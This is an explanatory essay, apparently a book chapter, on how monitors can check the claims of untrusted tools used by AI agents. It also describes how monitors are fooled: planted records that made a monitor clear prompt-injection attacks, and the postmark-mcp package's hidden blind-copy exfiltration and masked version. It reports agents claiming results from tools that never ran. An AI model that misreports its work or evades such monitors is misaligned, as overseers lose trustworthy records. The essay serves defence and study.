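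According to *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), an effect-based monitor cannot enforce anything about behaviour it doesn't observe. If a newly added tool causes an effect that bypasses the monitor, the paper's enforcement theorem no longer applies. Vetting the code beforehand cannot fully solve this problem because, the paper argues, no procedure can decide in every case whether a tool written in a general-purpose programming language will ever cause a forbidden effect.

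Shi and colleagues' survey of MCP servers roughly indicates how often the assumption fails, because the second half of their definition of inconsistency is almost the same formula. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in about one in 36 of the tools that had a description. A developer who wrote an Agenra policy from one of those descriptions would probably copy the omission into the policy, and the proofs would rest on a false premise.

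### A payee the monitor wrongly treats as known

A monitor can check where a value came from instead of trusting a single reply. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for such checks, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The test applied the rules to recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers try to hijack agents with planted instructions. It did not rerun the agents, so the results show what a monitor would have flagged, not what it would have prevented.

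The simplest payment rule flagged any transfer that lacked an earlier approval. The recordings contain no approvals, so in practice the rule flagged every financial action. On banking tasks with the model GPT-4o, it caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A more selective rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. It caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, so this was a drop from 11 false alarms to 6, but the same pattern held in 700 harmless runs pooled across models.

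The second rule is better because it uses history, but an attacker can write into that history. In the 403 attacked banking runs that the rule had flagged, the researchers added one line naming the attacker's account to the text the monitor read. When the line looked like a structured record or a quotation of one, the monitor treated the attacker as a known payee and withdrew its flag in 94.0% of the runs. A parallel rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 runs. A mention in ordinary prose had no effect. The agents' actions were the same, so the planted line changed only the monitor's decisions.

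Kekatos and colleagues counted a payee as known only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup that the agent actually made. Accepting payees only from tool results would not have solved the problem, because the planted text could itself pass for a tool result. The email rule already had that restriction. With the lookup requirement, the planted line reversed none of the flags in either group. The monitor caught the same 403 of 576 banking attacks and 203 of 518 email attacks, with no additional false alarms.

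The new rule works because it adds something planted text cannot change, the monitor's direct observation of the agent's calls. A planted record matches none of those calls. The rule therefore checks whether a record is authentic, not whether its contents are accurate. The researchers say it does not cover a compromised tool or an attacker who can forge a matching lookup. The invoice agent's lookup was real, so the fraudster's account number would pass.

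The weak rule and the strong rule gave identical results on recordings without planted lines. A company that tested its monitor only on such recordings could not tell which rule the monitor used.

### True answers to the wrong question

A monitor can also fail when every tool replies truthfully. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 language models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In some runs, the test software intercepted the agent's first tool call before the tool ran and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or one patient's identifier for another's. The tool replied correctly about Manchester, and the agent received the reply as if it were about London. This tested corrupted requests rather than dishonest tools, but to a monitor that sees only a well-formed call and a well-formed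 reply, it looks much like a server returning a true answer about the wrong entity.

Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same task and model, but only one included the swap. The share of wrong results rose from 52.4% without the swap to 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the run with the swap executed its calls without a format error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents rarely recovered by noticing the wrong reply and repeating the call correctly.

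The study also included a monitor that uses fixed rules and no language model. It makes the agent abstain after a second tool error or badly formed call, or if the final answer contains a number that no tool returned. The error rule fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a swapped argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one, so it did not detect the swaps. A call about Manchester is no more likely to cause an error than a call about London. The number rule is also unlikely to catch the swap, since a temperature for Manchester does appear in the tool's reply.

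The monitor also reduced the number of correct answers. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent got 144 right without the monitor and 41 right with it. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks, of which the agent had got 100 wrong and 86 right without it. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have avoided about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance. The other 17 lost answers were on tasks where the monitor did not abstain. They probably reflect variation between runs, which may also account for some of the 86. Abstentions were also unusually common in this test because the prompt did not show the model what arguments each tool expected, which led to many badly formed calls.

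A check for the swap itself would compare the arguments the tool received with the user's request. Gurram tried this on recorded runs, and it separated the altered runs from the others, though partly because of how the test was built. The invoice gateway already makes this comparison for the amount.

Agents sometimes report results from tools that never ran. This happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and the true shares are probably higher because the classifier missed some cases. The test software was largely responsible, because it accepted a final answer even when the model had written it together with a tool request, before the tool could run. Gurram's monitor could not catch these false reports because it had no tool reply to compare with the answer. A gateway that keeps its own log of calls could catch them, because the log would have no entry for the call.

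Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) call this kind of record hard evidence in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. By their definition, evidence is hard if a fixed procedure can check it against an outside reference without access to the agent's internal state, and soft if it depends on what the model wrote. They examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven record what tools return, but only two require evidence before accepting a task as complete, and one of those is a benchmark, not a product.

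The definition is about agents that misreport their own work, and it needs care when the tool belongs to someone else. A logged "sent" is hard evidence that the payment tool returned that word, so the log can expose an agent that made up a reply. But the log contains only the tool's self-report as evidence that the supplier has the money. Ng and colleagues also propose linking log entries with hashes so that any later edit can be detected, but the hashes would not show whether the tool's original report was true.

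## Can the monitor see what the tool did without asking it?

The monitor can check whether the €8,400 really moved by looking for evidence in places the payment tool does not control. There are four main observation points, places where the monitor records events for itself.

| Observation point | What it shows | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call channel | The agent's request and the tool's reply | Everything the tool does in between | The tool, which writes the reply |
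| Operating system | Files, processes and connections of a tool on the company's own machine | The meaning of encrypted data, and all the work of a remote tool | An administrator, or malware that has taken over the system's core |
| Network exit | The address, time and volume of outgoing traffic | The contents of encrypted requests, and traffic between outside servers | Whoever controls the firewall |
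| Records of the affected system | The resulting state, such as a bank statement | Changes not yet recorded, and effects elsewhere | The system's operator, or anyone with a credential that can edit the records |

The operating system can reveal more about a local tool than the call channel does. Suppose a scanner's developer annotated it as read-only. The company can run it in a sandbox that blocks all changes to files and logs each attempt. If the scanner tries to change a file's permissions, the log shows that the annotation is wrong, without anyone having to read the code. An empty log is weaker evidence, because the scanner may misbehave only on files it hasn't yet been run on. For a remote tool, the company's operating system records little more than the client's connection to it.

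A firewall at the network exit can likewise log each attempt to reach an address outside an approved list. It can't read the contents of an encrypted connection unless the company decrypts the traffic there.

### Reading back a payment

The last row of the table is the basis for read-back, which means checking a claimed effect by reading the resulting state through a channel the tool does not control. For the supplier's invoice it works like this:

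1. Before the call, the monitor signs in to the bank with its own read-only credential. It saves the balance (say €52,300), the list of payees and the recent transactions.
2. It records the agent's request, which is €8,400 to a particular account, with the invoice number as the reference.
3. It lets the call through and stores the reply, "sent".
4. It signs in to the bank again, fetches the statement and picks out the transactions that were not there before.
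5. It compares these with the request by amount, receiving account and number of payments, and compares the new payee list with the old one.

One new payment of €8,400 to the right account, with the payee list unchanged, confirms the report. Two such payments mean the tool paid twice, and an unfamiliar payee is a side effect that the reply may not have mentioned. The comparison also works when the tool returns an error, because if the statement shows the payment anyway, the monitor can stop the agent from retrying.

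The first step, recording a baseline, is easy to skip, but without it the monitor could mistake last month's payment for today's if the supplier bills the same amount every month. The balance alone is unreliable because a colleague may pay another bill in the meantime.

The separate credential keeps the payment tool out of the check. The credential should be read-only so that the check can't move money. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) treats read-only access as critical because a monitor can then repeat the check without causing new side effects. Its verifiers report that the intended effect is present, that it is absent, or that the state is inconclusive.

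*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested whether such checks help agents. The test tasks included false claims of success, and reports of failure or uncertainty when the requested change had happened. Across 144 matched pairs of runs, checking the actual state reduced incorrect final claims by 0.2778 on the paper's utility scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). This does not estimate the benefit in ordinary use, because the tasks were designed so that reports would not match what had happened. The benefit also varied by model, and a GPT model gained nothing, apparently because it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid the errors the check was meant to correct.

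When the state is unstructured, a language model may have to do the comparison, and the tool's or agent's account could influence it. *StateAct* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer, withholds that account. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate checker receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine, with editing blocked. The checker must find the file or database that the instruction names and inspect what the agent saved there. It rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent created. A monitor for the invoice could do the same by giving its checker the request and the bank statement but not the word "sent".

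### The end-to-end argument

The reasoning behind read-back is older than AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that must copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage. The disk at A may return wrong data, software on either machine may garble the file while copying it, the network may lose or repeat a packet, and either machine may crash halfway.

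Saltzer and colleagues preferred checking the result to strengthening every step, because the latter requires every program along the way to be correct, including programs that the file-transfer programmer didn't write. The sender stores a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) with the original. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. The transfer counts as complete only if the checksums match. If they don't, the program can start again.

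A more reliable network would not remove the need for this check, because it would deal with only one of the threats. In the paper's example from M.I.T., the network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But the checksums didn't protect data while a gateway copied it inside its own memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes there about once in every million bytes. It corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

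The argument also covers acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent an acknowledgement to the sender whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the application on that computer could report that.

The payment tool is an intermediary, and the action that matters happens in the bank's ledger, so "sent" is not that kind of report, although it first appears to be. Notes from UT Austin (2025) quote the paper's caution that the argument is a guideline and that designers must take care in identifying the end points. For the invoice, the end points are the company's request and the bank account.

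A dishonest tool also violates the original example's assumption that the only threats are faults and crashes. The program on B receives the whole file, so a dishonest version could compute the correct checksum in memory and return it without saving the file. The monitor therefore has to read the saved file itself or get the reading from a source other than the tool.

Checks along the way still save work. Saltzer and colleagues treat a more reliable network as a way to reduce retries, worth having if it takes little effort to provide. Similarly, an accurate error message from a tool lets the monitor investigate at once instead of waiting for the statement.

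### The postmark-mcp incident

In September 2025, a tool gave fully accurate replies while copying its users' email to a stranger. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, had written an experimental MCP server that let an agent send email through a customer's Postmark account. Postmark offered the server on the code-hosting site GitHub but says it had not published it in the npm package library. On 15 September, an outside developer published a copy there under the same name, postmark-mcp, according to The Hacker News (2025).

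The package was an impersonation from the start, but it was harmless at first. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of each email to an address the developer controlled. Koi's monitoring software flagged a change in behaviour, and the company's researchers then read the code. The developer did not answer when they asked for an explanation, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies that users had already installed kept forwarding mail.

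Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of the last version, 1.0.18. After each email, the tool returned a success message with Postmark's message ID, the recipient and the subject. The examples in Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* show the genuine server returning the same items. The email had gone to that recipient and the ID was real, but the reply left out the second recipient.

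Two other details in the code would have misled a monitor. The server still reported its version to clients as 1.0.0, so a client that relied on that number would have missed the update. The malicious line was also only in the ordinary sending tool. Emails sent from a stored template had no hidden copy, so a check that used only templates would have found nothing wrong.

The scale of the attack is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations used the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, but it called these figures guesses. It based them on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of those led to active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. ReversingLabs, another security company, thought the attack might have been only a test, because the genuine project had just two stars on GitHub.

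Some accounts also make the period of good behaviour sound longer than it was. Koi warns of tools that are legitimate "for months", and *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites postmark-mcp's clean history across fifteen versions. According to Snyk's timeline, all fifteen came out within about two days. A company that waited a month before adopting any new package would never have installed this one.

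### Where the hidden copy was visible

The call channel could not have revealed the copy. The agent's request named one recipient, and the reply named the same one.

The operating system would have shown a mail program connecting to Postmark, which the program was supposed to do. If the company had kept a hash of the program's files when it approved them, the operating system could also have shown that they had since changed. That change would have been a reason to read the new code, which was possible because the package ran on the user's own machine.

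Snyk advised companies to block the attacker's domain at the network exit. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not have stopped these copies, because the program never contacted that domain. It put the extra address inside its normal encrypted request to Postmark, and Postmark's own machines delivered the copy. A gateway that decrypted the request could have found the extra address and compared it with the agent's call.

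Checking the supplier's inbox would not have helped either. According to Postmark's *changes to the way we handle headers when sending with SMTP*, the company never includes the list of blind-copy recipients in the messages it delivers.

The best evidence was in the customer's own Postmark account. According to Postmark's *Messages API* documentation, the record of each sent message lists every recipient, including blind copies. A monitor that compared those recipients with the agent's request would have caught the first stolen email. Message counts would not have revealed any of the thefts, because Postmark counts an email to several recipients as one message. Koi and Postmark told users to check their email logs, but Postmark deletes messages after 45 days unless the customer chooses another period.

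The weakness of this check is that the search requires a server token, the same kind of credential the sending tool holds. The monitor's key would therefore not be read-only, unlike its key at the bank.

### Where read-back fails

Read-back depends on a source that the tool's vendor doesn't control, and it can be hard to tell whether a source meets that condition. Suppose the payment vendor offers a web page with the company's transaction history. If the page draws on the same database as the tool's replies, a false entry will appear in both. An accounting program that imports its "bank feed" through the payment vendor has the same problem. The fake Postmark package included a tool that fetched real delivery statistics from Postmark, but the figures passed through the attacker's program on the way.

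Delays are a more ordinary difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool reports 10,000 payments a month as sent, two of those reports are false, and 1% of the real payments take more than an hour to appear on the statement. A monitor that raises an alarm for each payment still missing after an hour will raise about 102 alarms, 100 of them false. If it waits three days, by which time all but 0.01% of real payments have appeared, it will raise about three alarms, two of them genuine, but two suppliers will have gone unpaid for those three days.

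A false alarm does more harm if it triggers a retry. *Verified Tool Calls* warns that an overly strict verifier can cause retries when a system is slow to update, and the company would then pay the invoice twice. The network can't catch the duplicate because, as Saltzer and colleagues point out, a retry by the application looks like a new message. The "inconclusive" answer lets the monitor keep checking without telling the agent that the payment failed.

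A tool can also make a change and undo it before anyone checks. If a payment tool sends €8,400 to an outside account in the morning and gets it back by the afternoon, the evening balance will be correct. The bank's list of transactions will still show both transfers, which is another reason to compare transactions and not just balances. If a local tool gives everyone access to a folder for a minute and then revokes it, snapshots of the folder from before and after would be identical, so the monitor would need an operating-system log of permission changes.

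Copying is the hardest case to detect because reading data normally changes nothing. The attacker's hidden copies were unusual because they left an entry in a record the victim could search. The same server token also gives access to the text of stored messages, so a malicious tool could read weeks of old mail without adding a recipient. The code that Snyk published did not do this, but comparing recipients would not have revealed it if it had.

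With a remote tool, the company also loses most of its other ways to observe what the tool did. If the fake package had run on the developer's own server, the company's firewall would have recorded a connection to that server for each email, which is normal for a remote tool. The customer's Postmark account would have listed the copies if the developer had still used it to send them. But if he had saved each email to his own disk, no record available to the company would have shown it.

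### Limiting what the tool can do

A company can still limit the damage from actions it cannot observe, for example by restricting where a local tool can send data. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits a tool's files, programs and network destinations from within the core of the operating system. It blocked every attempt by a malicious tool to send data directly to an unlisted address, but data from earlier calls got through in every trial when a tool that reads text from images hid it in a request to its approved service.

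The researchers then generated 91 variants of malicious tools and tested them against a list of approved destinations. The list stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address and none of the 20 that used an approved one. Those proportions reflect how the researchers built the set, so they don't predict how many real attacks a company would stop. The list blocks the simplest way to send data out and logs any tool that tries it, but the fake Postmark package would have passed because it contacted only Postmark.

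Aun and colleagues propose limiting the data that a tool receives. Their system starts the tool in a clean process that never holds user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of that process, gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to see, and discards the copies afterwards. Hidden code can still run, but it has no data that it would be unauthorised to send to that destination. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with disclosures in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other setups they tested. The system must run the tool itself, so it can't isolate code on a vendor's server. A company can still limit the data it sends to a remote tool. The payment service, for instance, needs an account number and an amount, but not the supplier's email.

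Even this system would probably not have stopped the hidden copies. Postmark was allowed to see the emails, and the malicious line only added one more recipient. Aun and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover harmful commands sent to a permitted destination.

For such commands, the company should limit what the tool can do with its credential. An ordinary Postmark server token lets the tool send email to anyone. The company could instead keep the token in its own small relay program and have the tool send its requests there. The relay would forward a request only if its recipients matched those in the agent's call. If the tool added an address, the relay would block the email.

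For the invoice, the company could ask its bank for a payment credential that can't add payees, can pay only accounts on an approved list and has a limit of €10,000 a day. If the bank enforces those limits, a dishonest payment tool could still return a false "sent", but it could not send money to its own account or empty the balance. A second payment of €8,400 on the same day would also fail. The approved list could also stop the payment to the fraudster who changed the supplier's details, unless the company built the list from the same directory.

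## Can a result be checked by calculation or against a second source?

Read-back can confirm "sent" because a payment leaves an entry in the bank's records. The directory and the scanner are only supposed to look things up, so there is no effect to read back. The monitor has to test their answers (an account number and the word "clean") directly, either by doing a calculation on an answer or by asking a second source the same question.

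### Answers that are cheaper to check than to produce

A monitor can use a tool it doesn't trust at all when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, and the check works no matter who found the answer or how.

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check of this kind for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying large ones is much of the work in running a language model. Suppose a company sends two square matrices, $A$ and $B$, to an outside computing service, which returns a third, $C$, and claims that it is their product. The monitor could multiply $A$ by $B$ itself, but then the company wouldn't need the service. Freivalds' test is cheaper:

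1. After the reply arrives, the monitor picks a column $r$ of random zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, then multiplies $A$ by the result, which gives $A(Br)$.
3. It multiplies $C$ by $r$.
4. If $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ, it rejects $C$.

The test saves work by ordering the multiplications so that it only multiplies a matrix by a single column, which is far quicker than multiplying two matrices. Each round does this three times. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and columns, a round takes at most three million multiplications, while computing $AB$ by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

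A correct product always passes. To see what happens to a wrong one, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. There are four possible columns of zeros and ones, and two of them expose the error.

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
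| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A wrong product of any size passes one round with probability at most 1/2. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) gives a short proof. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry in some row $i$ and column $j$. With every other number in $r$ fixed, switching the $j$th from 0 to 1 changes the $i$th number of $Dr$ by exactly that entry, so at least one of the two settings makes it nonzero and exposes the error. The monitor picks each setting half the time.

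Each round uses a fresh random column, so the rounds are independent, and a wrong product passes all 20 with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. For the matrices above, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the work of computing the product.

The monitor has to choose $r$ after the service replies, and the service must not be able to predict it. If the service knew that $r$ would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column of $C$ without being detected. Another method, the Huang-Abraham scheme, uses fixed checksums on rows and columns, and *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many patterns of error satisfy them. A dishonest service can deliberately produce one of these patterns, which hardware faults would produce only by accident.

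Drawing the random numbers from a wider range makes each round more reliable. According to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on handing a language model's computations to outside machines, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/|\mathbb{F}|$ if the numbers come from a finite field $\mathbb{F}$ (a number system with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements). With a billion elements, one round is about as reliable as 30 rounds of zeros and ones. *Maverick* also notes that if the service only multiplies a matrix by a single column, the test takes about as long as the multiplication itself. If the same matrix comes up in call after call, the monitor can recover some of the saving by doing the slow part of the test once and reusing the result, provided the service never learns the random numbers.

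### Programs that prove their answers

Freivalds' test checks the service's output without examining how the service produced it. Computer scientists call this program checking. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) credits Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* with bringing it to wide attention. Program checking suits upstream tools because it works on a program's ordinary output, so the vendor doesn't have to change anything.

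A certifying algorithm needs the vendor's help. With each answer it returns a witness, which is evidence that a simple program can use to confirm the answer. Suppose a company wants to divide its accounts staff into two teams so that nobody is on the same team as someone whose payments they approve. An ordinary planning tool would answer only "possible" or "impossible". With "possible", a certifying tool would also return the two lists of names, which the monitor can check against the approval records. With "impossible", it might return a ring of three people: Ann approves Ben's payments, Ben approves Carla's and Carla approves Ann's. Teams can't alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of people, so two neighbours must end up on the same team. The monitor only has to confirm that the three approvals exist.

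Alkassar and colleagues trace the practical use of the idea to a bug. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, added a program that tests whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it. The developers took days to find the mistake. They later extended the program so that when it reports "impossible", it also shows where the network contains one of two small patterns that can't be drawn without a crossing. A theorem from 1930 guarantees that every undrawable network contains one of these patterns, but a user can check an answer without the theorem by confirming that the pattern is there and can't be drawn.

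The checker can be wrong too. One LEDA program pairs up items, such as a dating service's clients, so that as many as possible have a partner. A published version of its checker confirmed that no larger number of pairs was possible but did not check that no item appeared in two pairs. Alkassar and colleagues therefore recommend formally proving that the checker's code is correct, which is realistic because the checker is much shorter than the program it checks. They knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the same scheme to tools that verify other software.

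Few of an agent's everyday questions have witnesses like these. A scanner that reports malware could point to the harmful code for someone to examine, but one that reports a file as clean has nothing to point to. A vendor could perhaps prove that a very restricted type of file is harmless, but no general method can prove that of every program, for much the same reason that none can vet every tool's code in advance.

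### Twenty hashes for a million records

The directory looks up the account number rather than calculating it, and a false reply may mean that the tool returned something that isn't in the data. If the data's publisher cooperates, the monitor can rule this out with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

For a directory of four records, the publisher hashes each record to get four short fingerprints, $h_1$ to $h_4$. It hashes $h_1$ and $h_2$ together to get $h_{12}$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ together to get $h_{34}$. It then hashes $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ together to get the root, a single fingerprint of the whole directory, and publishes it. To prove that record 3 belongs to the directory, the tool returns the record with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The monitor hashes the record, hashes the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, hashes that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the published root. Changing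 one digit of the record would change every hash on the way up to the root. To pass off a false record, a tool would have to find other data that leads to the same root, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to do that.

The proof grows slowly because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a directory of about a million records contains 20 hashes. At a typical 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes.

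These proofs are widely used. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a 2026 IETF draft, would build a proof of this kind into the certificate itself. The monitor must always get the root from somewhere other than the tool, because a tool that supplied both the root and the proof could build a tree around any record.

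### Proving that nothing is missing

Now suppose the company wants to know whether banks have reported the supplier's account for fraud. A screening tool searches a list of reported accounts and returns "no match". A membership proof can't verify this result, because it can only show that an account is on the list. The tool may have searched only half the list, or it may have found the account and returned "no match" anyway.

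The internet's naming system had to solve this problem, since an attacker can cut people off from a website by falsely reporting that its name doesn't exist. According to *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014), a signed statement that reads "no such name" would not prevent this, because an attacker could save one and send it in reply to any question, including questions about names that do exist. Signing a separate denial for each name would have meant signing on demand, which was too slow for the hardware of the time and would have put the secret key on every server.

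The designers instead had the publisher sort the names and sign each gap between neighbours. In Gieben and Mekking's example, the list contains "a" and "d", and a signed record shows that "d" comes directly after "a". Anyone who asks for "b" gets that record and can work out that "b" isn't on the list. In a real case from CircleID's *Cryptographic Tools for Non-Existence in DNS* (2021), a query for example.arpa returned a reply showing that there were no names between e164.arpa and home.arpa.

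A hash tree can also prove that an account is not on the fraud list if the publisher sorts the accounts before building the tree. The tool proves that two accounts on the list are neighbours and that the supplier's number would fall between them. For a question with several answers, such as all the reports from March, the tool must return an unbroken run of records that includes the last one before March and the first one after it. Unlike a proof of membership, a proof of completeness depends on the publisher having sorted the list properly, which the monitor must trust or check. The proof also reveals the neighbours, which may be confidential. A later version of the naming system's records hides them by sorting hashes of the names.

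These proofs don't show that a record is true. The fraudster who phoned the directory's vendor changed the supplier's record before the vendor built its next tree. The new root therefore covers the false account number, the 20 hashes check out, and the company pays the thief. Nobody has reported his account yet, so the tool can also prove that it isn't on the fraud list. If the monitor kept last month's proof, it can detect that the account number has changed since then, which is a hint that something may be wrong.

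### Voting

Checking a second source can catch a false record even when the record has a valid proof of membership. Suppose the monitor asks three directories for the supplier's account number and accepts any answer that at least two of them return. One dishonest directory can't change the result if the other two are right. In general, a majority vote among $2f + 1$ sources gives the right answer even if $f$ of them lie, as long as the other $f + 1$ are right.

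The formula assumes that all the remaining sources are right. If one of the two honest directories still lists an account that the supplier closed last year, and the dishonest directory returns the same account number, the outdated number wins the vote two to one.

It also matters whether the sources make their mistakes independently. If three honest directories are each wrong about 5% of suppliers, and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong about a given supplier only 0.7% of the time. If all three copy from one another, the figure is 5%.

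### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

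Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

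Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases.

All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved both universities, so the shared failures didn't come from students at one university copying each other. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they make is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The student with the most experience of this sort of programming shared several faults with others.

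Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed in about 700 cases per million, and that three versions picked at random would have lacked a correct majority in about 37, a rate 19 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, that rate would have been about one case per million. A vote of all 27 would have been right every time, because no more than eight versions failed on the same case.

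Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, which concerned one small program written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience. They wrote that voting may still be worthwhile if engineers allow for shared failures. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

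Cost used to limit the method, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them. These versions may not be independent, because models trained on much the same text may well repeat the same misconceptions, as the students did.

A monitor can also halt an action when its sources disagree, rather than take a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected the system if they disagreed by too much. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. Two sources are enough for this, since the monitor only needs to know that one of them is wrong. The company could hold any payment for which two directories return different account numbers. If each directory is wrong about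 5% of suppliers, and their errors are independent, the company would hold about one payment in ten.

### Two directories, one database

The company now subscribes to a second directory from a different vendor, but both vendors buy their supplier data from the same wholesaler. If the fraudster gets the wholesaler to change the record, both directories return his account number, and the monitor counts their agreement as confirmation.

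The company could not tell from the replies that the two directories share a source. Both vendors are honest, and both replies are authentic. Before treating the second directory as a check on the first, the company would have to ask both vendors where their data comes from, which a vendor may regard as a trade secret. The company can also test both directories on old records. If they contain the same misspelled street names, they probably share a source.

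The company may do better with sources other than directories. Its own payment history shows which account it paid for the supplier's last ten invoices, and the fraudster can't edit that with a telephone call. An employee can also ring the supplier, using a number from the original contract because the fraudster may have changed the ones in the directory and on the invoice. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account. A new supplier has no payment history, so the monitor has fewer sources to check.

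### False readings that add up

A monitor can also look for mismatches between figures from different sources, since these figures often have to fit together. Power companies rely on this when a control centre estimates the flows across a grid from meter readings. There are more meters than unknown quantities, so a wrong reading usually conflicts with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows which false readings such a check can't detect.

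They use a standard simplified model of the grid:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of unknown quantities, $z$ is the list of meter readings, and $e$ is the list of small measurement errors. The matrix $H$ describes the layout of the grid and determines what each meter should read for given values of $x$. The control centre finds the best-fitting estimate, $\hat{x}$, and calculates $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, the distance between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the centre assumes that at least one reading is bad.

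Now let someone add a list of false amounts, $a$, to the readings. If $a = Hc$ for some $c$, then the false amounts are exactly what the meters would have added if the true quantities had changed by $c$. The estimate moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the difference stays the same:

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

For example, two power lines carry 10 and 20 megawatts into a substation. Each line has its own meter, and a third meter measures the total.

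| Readings: line 1, line 2, sum | Estimated flows | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 and 20 | 0 |
| 15, 20, 30 | 13.3 and 18.3 | 2.9 |
| 15, 20, 35 | 15 and 20 | 0 |

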